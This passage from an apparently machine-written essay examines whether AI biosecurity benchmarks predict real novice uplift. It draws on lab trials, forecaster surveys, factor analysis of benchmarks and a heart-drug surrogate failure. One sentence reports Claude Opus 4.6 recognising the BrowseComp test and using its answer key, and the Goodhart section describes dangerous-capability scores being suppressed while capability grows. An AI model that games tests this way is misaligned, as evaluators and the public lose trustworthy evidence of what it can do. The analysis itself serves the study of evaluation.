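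The researchers also divided the four tasks after pipetting into smaller steps. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps and behind at the final step of cloning. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but this is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three. The early steps are also easy. One is reporting that work has started, and another is requesting materials, whether or not they are the right ones. In cloning, participants with models made their first request sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

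Part of the extra progress therefore came from participants being more willing to begin. Hong and colleagues argue that this could still matter, because people who get further may eventually finish, and a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. The trial didn't follow anyone beyond that point, so nobody knows how many of those who got further would have finished.

### The same generation of models on a computer

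Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with models from the same generation. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based (in silico) biology tasks, some with models and some with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Models raised their average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, higher than the virologists' average.

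Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is almost certainly an odds ratio. They call the interval an odds-ratio interval, and the arithmetic fits. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by 3.4, but it multiplies the odds by

(0.17/0.83) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.9

Rounding in the two percentages could easily explain the remaining difference. If accuracy itself had increased 4.16-fold from 5%, it would have reached about 21%.

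Confusing risk ratios with odds ratios exaggerates the contrast between the computer study and the laboratory results. The cell-culture result, for example, has a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. For the three core tasks, the odds ratio is about 0.8, with a rough 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.0, which slightly overlaps the interval from the computer study. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain a gap this large.

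The two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates in science subjects | 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds on the question sets, 47 with technical backgrounds on the coding and design tasks |
| What the researchers graded | Cells, DNA and other samples | Answers, designs and code |
| Who described the problem to the model | The novice | Usually the expert who wrote the question |
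| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Models | Mid-2025, classifiers off | Mid-2025, ordinary safeguards |

Differences between the models are unlikely to explain much of the gap in results, since both groups relied on systems such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in biological knowledge would, if anything, favour the laboratory participants, because the ten people who answered the question sets had studied subjects such as English and film. But some participants in the computer study had experience testing and prompting language models, which may have helped them. Only ten people supplied all the results on six of the eight task sets, so those results depend heavily on how those particular people worked.

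The most convincing explanation is the nature of the task. About four-fifths of the participants with access to models asked them directly for answers, for example by pasting in the question. A novice can pass on a model's reply when researchers grade an answer, but laboratory work with cells requires the novice to carry out the procedure.

But on one of the computer tasks, a long problem in virus design, people with models scored lower (53%) than people without them (58%). Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants no longer had to find the relevant information. The result is shaky because the instructions accidentally left out a required section, but it suggests that models help less when people already have a good source, as Active Site's internet group might have had in a clear laboratory video.

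### What the forecasters expected

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. These are their median predictions for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
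| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Nearly everyone was too optimistic about novices, and the virologists were furthest off, but the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The virologists erred mostly by underestimating how hard the work is for beginners. Their two median forecasts imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole panel. The group that knew laboratory work best therefore expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. Its estimate was close to what the pooled analysis later found. The virologists' experience may have helped them judge how much a chatbot could add, while making them forget how long the work takes to learn.

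The panel was clearly wrong about how many extra people would succeed, but it could have been right about the proportional effect. The 15-point gap between the panel's medians is far outside the trial's interval for the gain, while their ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval for the risk ratio.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents learned the results and gave new estimates of the risk that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

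That is a small revision for people who had expected more than one in four of the model group to succeed, when only about one in twenty did. They lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus from start to finish considerably more. The difference is reasonable because the outbreaks in question include laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, which don't depend on what a beginner can do.

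The respondents did think better laboratory results would matter. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast of the model group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A trial of the same size could not reliably distinguish 7% from the 5.2% found in 2025, so one new trial might not show whether the models had improved.

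### What failed

Active Site's trial can't show whether higher benchmark scores go with higher uplift, because participants switched freely between models and the trial gives only one result for the mixture. It does show that benchmark scores above the experts' did not guarantee a large benefit to novices in the laboratory. The models may have lacked the knowledge the tasks required, or the novices may have failed to elicit it or been unable to carry out the good advice they received.

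The cloning task provides the best evidence that the models lacked necessary knowledge. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and reagents, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Choosing materials from a list requires no manual skill, yet the model group did it no better than the internet group. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is not good evidence that a model can help with this task, because SecureBio left general molecular biology out of the test.

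Some of those wrong answers may have resulted from bad questions, since the novices had to describe their problems without an expert's help. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to OpenAI's or Google's models, so the models had only those participants' descriptions to work from.

The computer study has stronger evidence of this problem. On a test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 49%, and novices using models scored 25%. On another benchmark, LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. The novices scored well below the models even though experts had written the questions. On a very hard general exam, however, novices with models beat the best model alone (28% compared with 21%).

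If poor use of the models were the main problem in the laboratory, heavier users might have done better. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in cell culture, but their interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73, is too wide to show whether heavier use helped. Some participants may also have used the models more because they were stuck.

The remaining explanation is tacit skill, which people acquire by watching and practising and can't fully put into words. Examples include keeping a sample sterile and seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that novices needed to see the work done. Between the second week and the eighth, model users became less convinced that models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

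But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation badly. Cell culture is supposed to depend on tacit skill more than most laboratory work, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. It is also the task on which models most plausibly helped. Cloning depends more on getting the information right, but the model group did slightly worse at it than the internet group.

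Tacit skill also can't easily explain a risk ratio near 1. Suppose success requires both correct instructions, which a novice obtains with probability q, and the skill to follow them, which she has with probability m. If the two are independent,

P(success) = q × m

If a model raises q from 0.4 to 0.8, the success rate doubles whatever the value of m. When m is 0.9, the rate rises from 36% to 72%, and a trial with 76 people in each group would almost certainly detect the change. When m is 1/6, the rate rises from 6.7% to 13.3%, and the same trial would probably miss it. Poor manual skill would therefore explain the low success rates in both groups and make any benefit from models hard to detect, but it would not remove the proportional benefit.

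The exception is when q and m are positively correlated. If the people who are skilled at lab work are also good at finding instructions online, the model's extra instructions go mostly to people who can't carry them out, and the ratio moves towards 1.

One way to separate knowledge from manual skill is to have a robot do the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a setting of a model that Active Site's participants could use, to write scripts for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA. A human assistant gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, told it where the DNA and reagents were, and passed on any error messages. All three laboratory runs produced DNA with the correct sequence.

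So a mid-2025 model could turn a standard protocol into successful laboratory work without a skilled person doing the pipetting. It succeeded in all three runs, but with so few runs, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. The model's task was also easier than the novices' because the researchers supplied the protocol and the right materials. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could have chosen the DNA fragments that Active Site's participants needed.

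### Why the explanation matters for the next forecast

A very high score came with little or no uplift, so someone who judges an evaluation only by its predictions might discount the next model's score. How large the discount should be depends on why uplift was low. If the models lacked knowledge of cloning, a newer model that has it could help novices much more. If the novices used the models poorly, a better interface could increase uplift without changing the score. If the novices lacked manual skill, scores could rise for years with few extra people completing the work, until someone provided a robot or good visual guidance.

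The 5.2% success rate is compatible with all three explanations, but they make different predictions that researchers can check. To tell them apart, researchers need a construct account in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, which here means an account of what the benchmark measures, what the laboratory task requires, and how the two connect.

| If the main problem was | An expert asks the model about the novices' problems | Novices receive a correct written protocol | A robot follows the model's instructions |
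|---|---|---|---|
| The model's knowledge | Answers are still wrong | Success rises | The work fails |
| The novices' use of the model | Answers become right | Success rises | The work succeeds if an expert writes the prompts |
| The novices' manual skill | Answers were already right | Success barely changes | The work succeeds |

Researchers could check the predictions about experts' questions without another trial, because Active Site kept its participants' conversations with the models. An expert could sample the points where participants got stuck in cloning, describe each one properly to the same model, and count how often the answer improved. This would take weeks instead of months and show how much of the cloning failure came from the models and how much from the questions.

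### What further trials would settle

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study compare people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together. Testing an AI alone in a laboratory requires something like Liu and colleagues' robot. The most valuable addition would be a group of novices who receive a correct written protocol for each harmless task. Their success rate would be a rough ceiling on what written advice from any model could achieve. If only 8% succeeded, better answers alone could not make novices much more dangerous at this kind of work within eight weeks. If half succeeded, the low success rate of 2025 would reflect the quality of the advice people were getting more than their manual skill, and a better model could quickly change the result.

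The groups would also have to be larger. Vaccaro and colleagues want a trial to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If that effect were a fivefold increase on Active Site's 6.6%, the standard formula gives about 45 people per group, so the 2025 trial was large enough to detect it. Even a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would take about 350 people per group. A cheaper option is to choose tasks that more novices can finish, although researchers would then learn less about the hardest steps.

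Very low success rates also make the measure Vaccaro and colleagues prefer, performance with AI divided by performance without it, unreliable. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. But if 2% of novices could do a task unaided, a group of 76 would contain no successes about 22% of the time. A single success in the group using AI would then trigger the warning. Reporting the gain in percentage points, with an uncertainty interval, avoids this problem.

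To test whether scores predict uplift, researchers should give each participant only one model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an equation that forecasts uplift from several benchmark scores:

U = β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from completed trials. This would quantify the correlates of uplift that SecureBio is looking for. With so few trials, though, researchers would probably have to use a single benchmark, chosen beforehand. The 2025 trial already gives them a reason to prefer one that covers cloning.

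Trials should also include people with more experience. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which novices often can't. A postgraduate who can already handle cells and DNA might therefore get much more out of the same model than a novice would. The upper limit of seven extra successes per hundred applies to beginners and may not hold for more experienced people.

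## Whether a score can predict well without measuring a distinct capability

Suppose researchers ran trials in which each participant used only one AI model, and found that virology scores predicted uplift well. Mathematics scores might have predicted it equally well, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. The virology score would then have predictive validity, but only as another measure of general capability. It would not help a developer tell which of two equally capable models was more dangerous in biology.

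### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains this. His idea led to factor analysis, a statistical method that accounts for the correlations among many tests with a few unobserved variables, called factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies this method to AI by treating benchmarks as test items and models as test-takers. Analysts interpret the variation that benchmarks share as a common ability. The remaining variation comes from things specific to each benchmark, such as its subject matter or mistakes in its answer key.

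With one factor, the equation is

xᵢⱼ = λⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j, and fᵢ is the model's general ability, both on scales with mean 0 and variance 1. The loading λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and eᵢⱼ is the rest of the score. If the eᵢⱼ terms are uncorrelated across benchmarks, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, if a virology test, a coding test and a history quiz have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the correlations are 0.72 between virology and coding, 0.63 between virology and history, and 0.56 between coding and history. In practice, the analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, for example because two biology tests correlate more strongly than their loadings imply, the analyst adds another factor.

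A construct has convergent evidence when tests meant to measure it correlate highly with each other, and discriminant evidence when those tests correlate less with tests of other things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of mathematics benchmarks. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with a history quiz, there is no reason to credit models with a distinct mathematical ability.

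Convergent evidence is easy to obtain for AI models because scores on nearly all benchmarks correlate. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the share at almost 70% on a different dataset. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share is typically 40 to 60% in human testing.

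A dominant factor summarizes correlations, and it doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability. Krakauer describes rival explanations from psychology, such as that tests draw on overlapping samples of many small skills. AI models' scores could also correlate because companies train them on much the same internet text and aim for good scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Companies also design each model to improve on the last, so later models are generally better than early ones across tasks.

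### Separating capability from size

Larger models do better on most tasks, so the general factor might mostly reflect size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of puzzles, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters in each model. Size therefore explains only some of the correlation.

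An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor 72% of the shared variation, and size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns considers the factor a stand-in for size. He proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores. In outline, for a model with nᵢ adjustable values,

capabilitiesᵢ = w log nᵢ + uᵢ

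transformed scoresᵢ = L × capabilitiesᵢ + eᵢ

The weights w give the effect of size on each capability, and uᵢ allows for differences in capability between models of the same size. L holds the loadings, and eᵢ is error specific to each set of puzzles. Kearns transforms the scores because accuracy levels off near chance and near 100%.

This model produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first appears in fairly small models and covers counting and simple formulas. The second covers sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and covers keeping track of things over several steps.

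Kearns then left out each set of puzzles in turn, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing set. His average squared error was 1.16. Predicting from size alone gave an error of 3.56 and did worse on all 19 sets, so the capabilities contain a lot of information that size doesn't. An existing method based on principal components had an error of 1.47, but Kearns's advantage over it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that advantage comes from a single set.

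His claim that the general factor is an illusion created by size is also weak. When he transformed the scores but left size out of the equations, he got nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation broke up the dominant factor. Even if size fully explained the factor, the ability could still be real, just as extra schooling can make a pupil better at every subject.

### Zhu's test of economic benchmarks

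Adjusting for size is rarely possible for the leading commercial models because companies don't publish their sizes. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is only slightly better documented. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 selected models and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

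Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. Zhu examined whether benchmarks of paid work, such as professional assignments and banking tasks, measure anything distinct from general ability. An evaluator should ask the same question about a virology test. The data come from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Of 421 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which measure paid work.

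Zhu decided in advance to keep a factor only if it accounted for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The twelve benchmarks each contributed one unit of variation. The first factor accounted for 9.53 of those units, far above its random level of 1.79, and the second accounted for 0.91, below its random level of 1.57. Zhu therefore kept one factor and found no separate economic factor.

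To measure how dominant the first factor was, Zhu extracted three anyway. Their contributions to the variation that benchmarks share were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the share of the first was

7.79 / (7.79 + 2.34 + 0.32) ≈ 74.5%

The first factor's share depends on the decision to extract three factors, since a single factor would have had 100% by definition. Release date accounted for about half the differences between models on the first factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The rule for choosing how many factors to keep still kept only one.

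When Zhu forced the date-adjusted data into three factors, the four economic benchmarks grouped together on one factor. Two tests that Zhu had not classed as economic, one of hard programming tasks and one of broad knowledge, also had high loadings on that factor, so the grouping is weak evidence for a distinct capability to do paid work.

In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. One forecast used the plain average of the eleven scores, and the other used three factors estimated from them. Both used ridge regression, which fits a linear equation but shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The difference in squared error was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

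The result depends on the forecasting method. In the table, a positive number means that the three factors predicted better than the average.

| Method | Reduction in squared error from using three factors |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.037 |
| Elastic net (another straight-line method) | 0.036 |
| Gradient boosting (tree-based) | −0.18 |
| Random forest (tree-based) | −0.23 |

Tree-based methods divide the cases into groups and predict an average for each group, so they need many cases to approximate a straight line well, and here there were only 96. They also had larger errors than ridge regression when given only the plain average. Zhu therefore trusts the straight-line methods more, which is reasonable. But the pre-analysis plan did not name a method, and an analyst who had committed to a random forest would have reported the opposite result. The loss with trees is also about five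 or six times as large as the gain with ridge regression.

The comparison with the average is also the only informative one. The first factor alone explained just 11% of the variation in the hidden scores, so several factors easily predicted better than one. That is oddly low for the factor that carries most of the shared variation, and Zhu notes that the data don't determine its direction well. The average represents general ability much better.

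Zhu's two tests can give conflicting results without either being wrong, because a second pattern in the scores may be too small to count as a factor under the rule but still improve a forecast slightly. That pattern doesn't have to be economic. With ridge regression, using several factors helped slightly more on the eight other benchmarks, where the average gain was 0.048, than on the four economic ones. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu also kept the other three among the predictors, and acknowledges not running the harder test of hiding all four at once.

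More importantly, Zhu predicts benchmarks from other benchmarks. The study has no outside criterion, such as how much useful work a model does for a company, so even a perfect forecast would show only that the benchmarks agree with one another. This limits Zhu's advice that benchmark builders run both tests on every new benchmark. A benchmark of a skill that no existing benchmark covers would be hard to predict from the others because it was new. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs an outside criterion, and dangerous-capability evaluations may often be of this kind.

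### Correlation from a shared time trend

An outside criterion isn't enough by itself, because the outcome may rise over time just as the scores do. Suppose a company releases twelve models. From one release to the next, the average benchmark score rises by 5 points and the average number of harm reports rises by 3. Both also vary randomly and independently around these trends, with standard deviations of 5 points and 3 reports. The reports might be rising only because the company has more users each year.

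The release numbers 1 to 12 have a variance of (12² − 1)/12, or about 11.9. The expected correlation between scores and reports is therefore about

r = (5 × 3 × 11.9) / √[(5² × 11.9 + 5²)(3² × 11.9 + 3²)] = 11.9/12.9 ≈ 0.92

A correlation of 0.92 looks like excellent predictive validity, but any quantity that rose as steadily, including the models' scores at chess, would do as well. The partial correlation, which measures the association left after removing release date, reveals this. Scores and reports each have a correlation of about 0.96 with release date, so the numerator of the partial correlation is

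0.92 − 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0

Once release date is known, the score adds nothing to the prediction. With only twelve models, though, an evaluator might not notice, because chance alone will often produce partial correlations as large as 0.5 in either direction when the true value is zero.

A partial correlation of zero doesn't prove that the capability is harmless either. Suppose the models' true hacking ability rises by exactly 5 points per release, the score measures it with some error, and each point of ability causes 0.6 extra reports. The numbers would look the same, and the partial correlation would again be zero, even though the score measures the capability that causes the harm. Zhu makes the related point that adjusting for date removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need models that depart from the trend, such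 as a recent model that is unusually bad at hacking.

### Biology and cyber scores

Scores on at least one well-known test of hazardous knowledge correlate closely with general ability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover topics close to dangerous information but exclude the most sensitive material. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared scores on tests like this with a measure of general ability built from twelve ordinary benchmarks. They worried mainly that developers could pass off general improvements as progress on safety.

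Scores on the biology questions had a correlation of −0.875 with general ability and −0.911 with training compute. The signs are negative because the scores were reversed so that higher meant safer, so more capable models tended to know more hazardous biology. The general ability measure accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks it was built from, which implies a typical correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, between each benchmark and the measure. By this rough comparison, the biology questions tracked general ability about as closely as the general benchmarks did.

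Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figure may not apply to the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are harder and more practical. But developers often use several tests together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that lists the virology test, WMDP, Cybench, and a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. If scores on all four mostly track general ability, high scores on all of them are much weaker evidence of dangerous capabilities than high scores on four independent tests would be.

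Two abilities can be separable even if they rise together in every ordinary model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers have lowered models' WMDP scores by retraining them, while largely preserving their general capabilities. This is good discriminant evidence, because it would be very hard to do if the score measured only general ability. The lower scores do not establish that the hazardous capability is gone, because the retraining may have disrupted the model's answers to this kind of question without removing all the knowledge behind them.

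Help with weapons also seems to vary by type of weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that one model's uplift was most worrying for radiological weapons. For chemical weapons, the model did not improve the science in people's plans, but its help in revising the practical side came close to the study's threshold for concern. A single general score can't show these differences within a model. It might still rank models correctly for each type of weapon, but testing that requires more than one model.

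### Added value over general ability

The decisive test is whether a dangerous-capability score improves forecasts of a real outcome when the forecaster already knows the model's release date and general ability. Psychologists call this incremental validity. For virology, researchers would compare two equations:

U = β₀ + β₁D + β₂G

U = β₀ + β₁D + β₂G + β₃V

U is the uplift in a laboratory trial, D is the release date, G is a measure of general ability, and V is the virology score. V adds information if the second equation has reliably smaller errors in cross-validation.

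For G, they could use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and multi-step tasks (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). They should first remove any biology tests from the index, because otherwise G would already contain some of the information they want to credit to V.

The close relationship between V and G makes this test expensive. If their correlation were 0.875, the figure for WMDP, and neither were related to release date, the variance of the estimate of β₃ would be larger than for unrelated scores by a factor of

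1 / (1 − 0.875²) ≈ 4.3

The researchers would need about four times as many models for the same precision, and every model requires a laboratory trial.

A cheaper approach is to create a model that has strong general abilities but little knowledge of virology, since the two usually go together. Researchers could take a strong model, retrain a copy to remove its virology knowledge, and check that the copy's general scores have barely changed. They would then randomly assign novices to the original or the copy and give everyone two harmless tasks, one in virology and one in an unrelated subject such as building an electronic circuit.

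| What the retraining did | Success at the virology task | Success at the circuit task |
|---|---|---|
| Removed knowledge that helps in the laboratory | Higher with the original | About equal |
| Lowered the score without affecting useful help | About equal | About equal |
| Damaged the model generally | Higher with the original | Higher with the original |

If 50% of novices succeeded at the virology task with the original model and 30% with the retrained copy, about 93 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The task would have to be easier than Active Site's core sequence, which hardly anyone completed. The experiment would show whether what the retraining removed matters in the laboratory, but one pair of models would not be enough to estimate β₃.

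Cybersecurity researchers could run the full comparison much sooner, because measuring how far a model gets in attacking a simulated network doesn't require recruiting novices. With about 31 models, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 between Cybench scores and success in the simulation, controlling for release date and general ability. The models should include weak and strong ones released at about the same time, and some that are unusually good or bad at hacking for their general ability. A simulated network is still a test, so a positive result would need to be confirmed in an experiment with real hackers and consenting companies.

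## Whether predictions hold when models, users and incentives change

Experiments with existing AI models can only show how scores relate to uplift among those models, but an evaluator wants to forecast uplift for the next one. If past models that scored s raised people's success by h(s) on average, she forecasts h(s) for a new model with that score, assuming it will help people as much as those did.

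Many ordinary changes can make that assumption false. Their effects are easiest to see on the made-up line used earlier. In the trials behind it, models that scored 40, 50 and 60 raised novices' success rates by 2, 5 and 8 percentage points, so uplift rises by 0.3 percentage points for each point of score.

### Leaks, weak prompting, new users and sudden gains

If test questions get into a model's training data, the model can answer them from memory. Suppose a new model could work out 40% of the answers by itself but has memorised a quarter of the test. It scores 25% plus 40% of the remaining 75%, or 55%. This causes a false alarm, because the line then forecasts an uplift of 6.5 points when the true uplift is 2.

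The error is more dangerous if the leak affected the old models instead. The evaluator would have learned from them that a score of 55 goes with an uplift of 2 points. She would then forecast 2 points for a new model that scored 55 without having seen the questions, when its actual uplift would be 6.5 points.

To catch leaks, SecureBio relies on private sets of questions and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that evaluators plant in a test's files. A model that can reproduce a canary string has probably seen the test. But a model can also find the answers while taking a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of the questions that it was probably taking BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it.

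Weak elicitation does little damage to a forecast if it is equally weak every time. If the evaluators' prompting always lowers a model's score by 10 points, the whole line relating scores to uplift shifts, and the forecasts are as good as before. Forecasts become less accurate when the size of the loss changes. Suppose a new model would score 70 with perfect prompting, which corresponds to an uplift of 11 points, but the evaluators' old tools suit it badly and lower its score by 30 points. It scores 40, the same as an older model that would have scored 50 with perfect prompting, so the evaluators forecast an uplift of only 5 points.

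The loss can also change after release, as it did when other researchers built better tools for GPT-4 Turbo to exploit software flaws. The model's score with the original tools would not have changed.

Uplift also depends on who is using the model and what equipment they have. The same model, with the same virology score, may help novices much more if they learn to photograph their samples and ask about the pictures, or if a cheap robot does the pipetting.

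Gains can also be abrupt once a skill becomes reliable. Suppose a project has 20 steps, the person gets one attempt at each, and a model's advice makes each step succeed with probability p. The whole project then succeeds with probability p²⁰, which is about 1% when p is 80%, 12% when p is 90%, and 82% when p is 99%. An evaluator extrapolating in a straight line from the first two results would forecast only a 22% chance of completing the project when p is 99%.

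The forecaster could have predicted the jump if she had known how many steps the task had and that nobody could retry a failed one. The curve is much gentler when people can retry. She needs to understand the task to choose the right curve, because a handful of past results won't tell her enough.

### Training aimed at the score

Scores can also lose their meaning because people have a stake in them. According to Goodhart's law, which began as an observation about economic policy, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies the law to AI evaluation and lists four versions of it taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

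A developer that must keep its virology score under some limit before it can release a model might train ten versions and release the one that scores lowest. If the versions are equally capable and each score has an independent random error of 2.3 points, the released version's score will be about 3.5 points too low on average, by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and harm holds over the usual range but fails outside it, as it does with sudden gains. In causal Goodhart, the developer changes something that affects the score but not the harm. In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the score on purpose. SecureBio can easily imagine an AI company suppressing its model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying capability keeps growing.

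Companies usually want high benchmark scores because they advertise them. A limit on dangerous capabilities gives them a reason to want low scores, and the resulting error is more harmful because it makes a model look safer than it is. This can happen without bad faith. A safety team that tries several ways of filtering the training data and keeps the one that lowers the virology score most is selecting for a low score, whether or not the model has become less useful to an attacker.

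A low score might also be genuine. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that diagnosing any of the four versions requires evidence of the mechanism behind it, not just a suspicious symptom.

### The heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

Doctors have decades of experience with this problem, because they often judge a treatment by a surrogate such as blood pressure or tumour size instead of waiting to see whether it prevents deaths. The best-known failure of a surrogate involves frequent extra heartbeats, a form of arrhythmia, in people who have had a heart attack. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that this arrhythmia is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications.

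Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, were very good at suppressing the extra heartbeats. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms before anyone had checked whether fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them.

By March 1989, doctors in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had tried antiarrhythmic drugs on 2,309 heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms, and the drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them. The doctors then randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, so the comparison included only patients for whom the treatment had worked, judged by the surrogate of arrhythmia suppression.

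The table gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. The early figures come from the *Preliminary report* (1989), and the final ones from a summary in Journal Watch (1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, early count | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, early count | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
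| All deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped that part of the trial after the early count showed that patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). In the final figures, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives these drugs as an example of the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes.

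The extra beats did predict death, and a doctor could have used them to identify the patients at greatest risk. The prediction failed when doctors used drugs to reduce the beats, because the drugs also affected survival in other ways. Fleming and DeMets think such unintended effects are the most important reason surrogates fail. A surrogate can also fail because it is only a by-product of the disease, or because the disease kills in several ways and the treatment blocks just one of them.

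Whether a surrogate works depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of older cholesterol-lowering treatments. On average, these treatments cut cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. A later trial found that a newer drug, simvastatin, cut cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%. Anyone who had forecast simvastatin's effect from the older treatments would have missed this reduction in mortality.

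A failure doesn't automatically carry over to new cases either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have often applied the arrhythmia trial's result to heart conditions the trial did not cover.

### Prentice's condition

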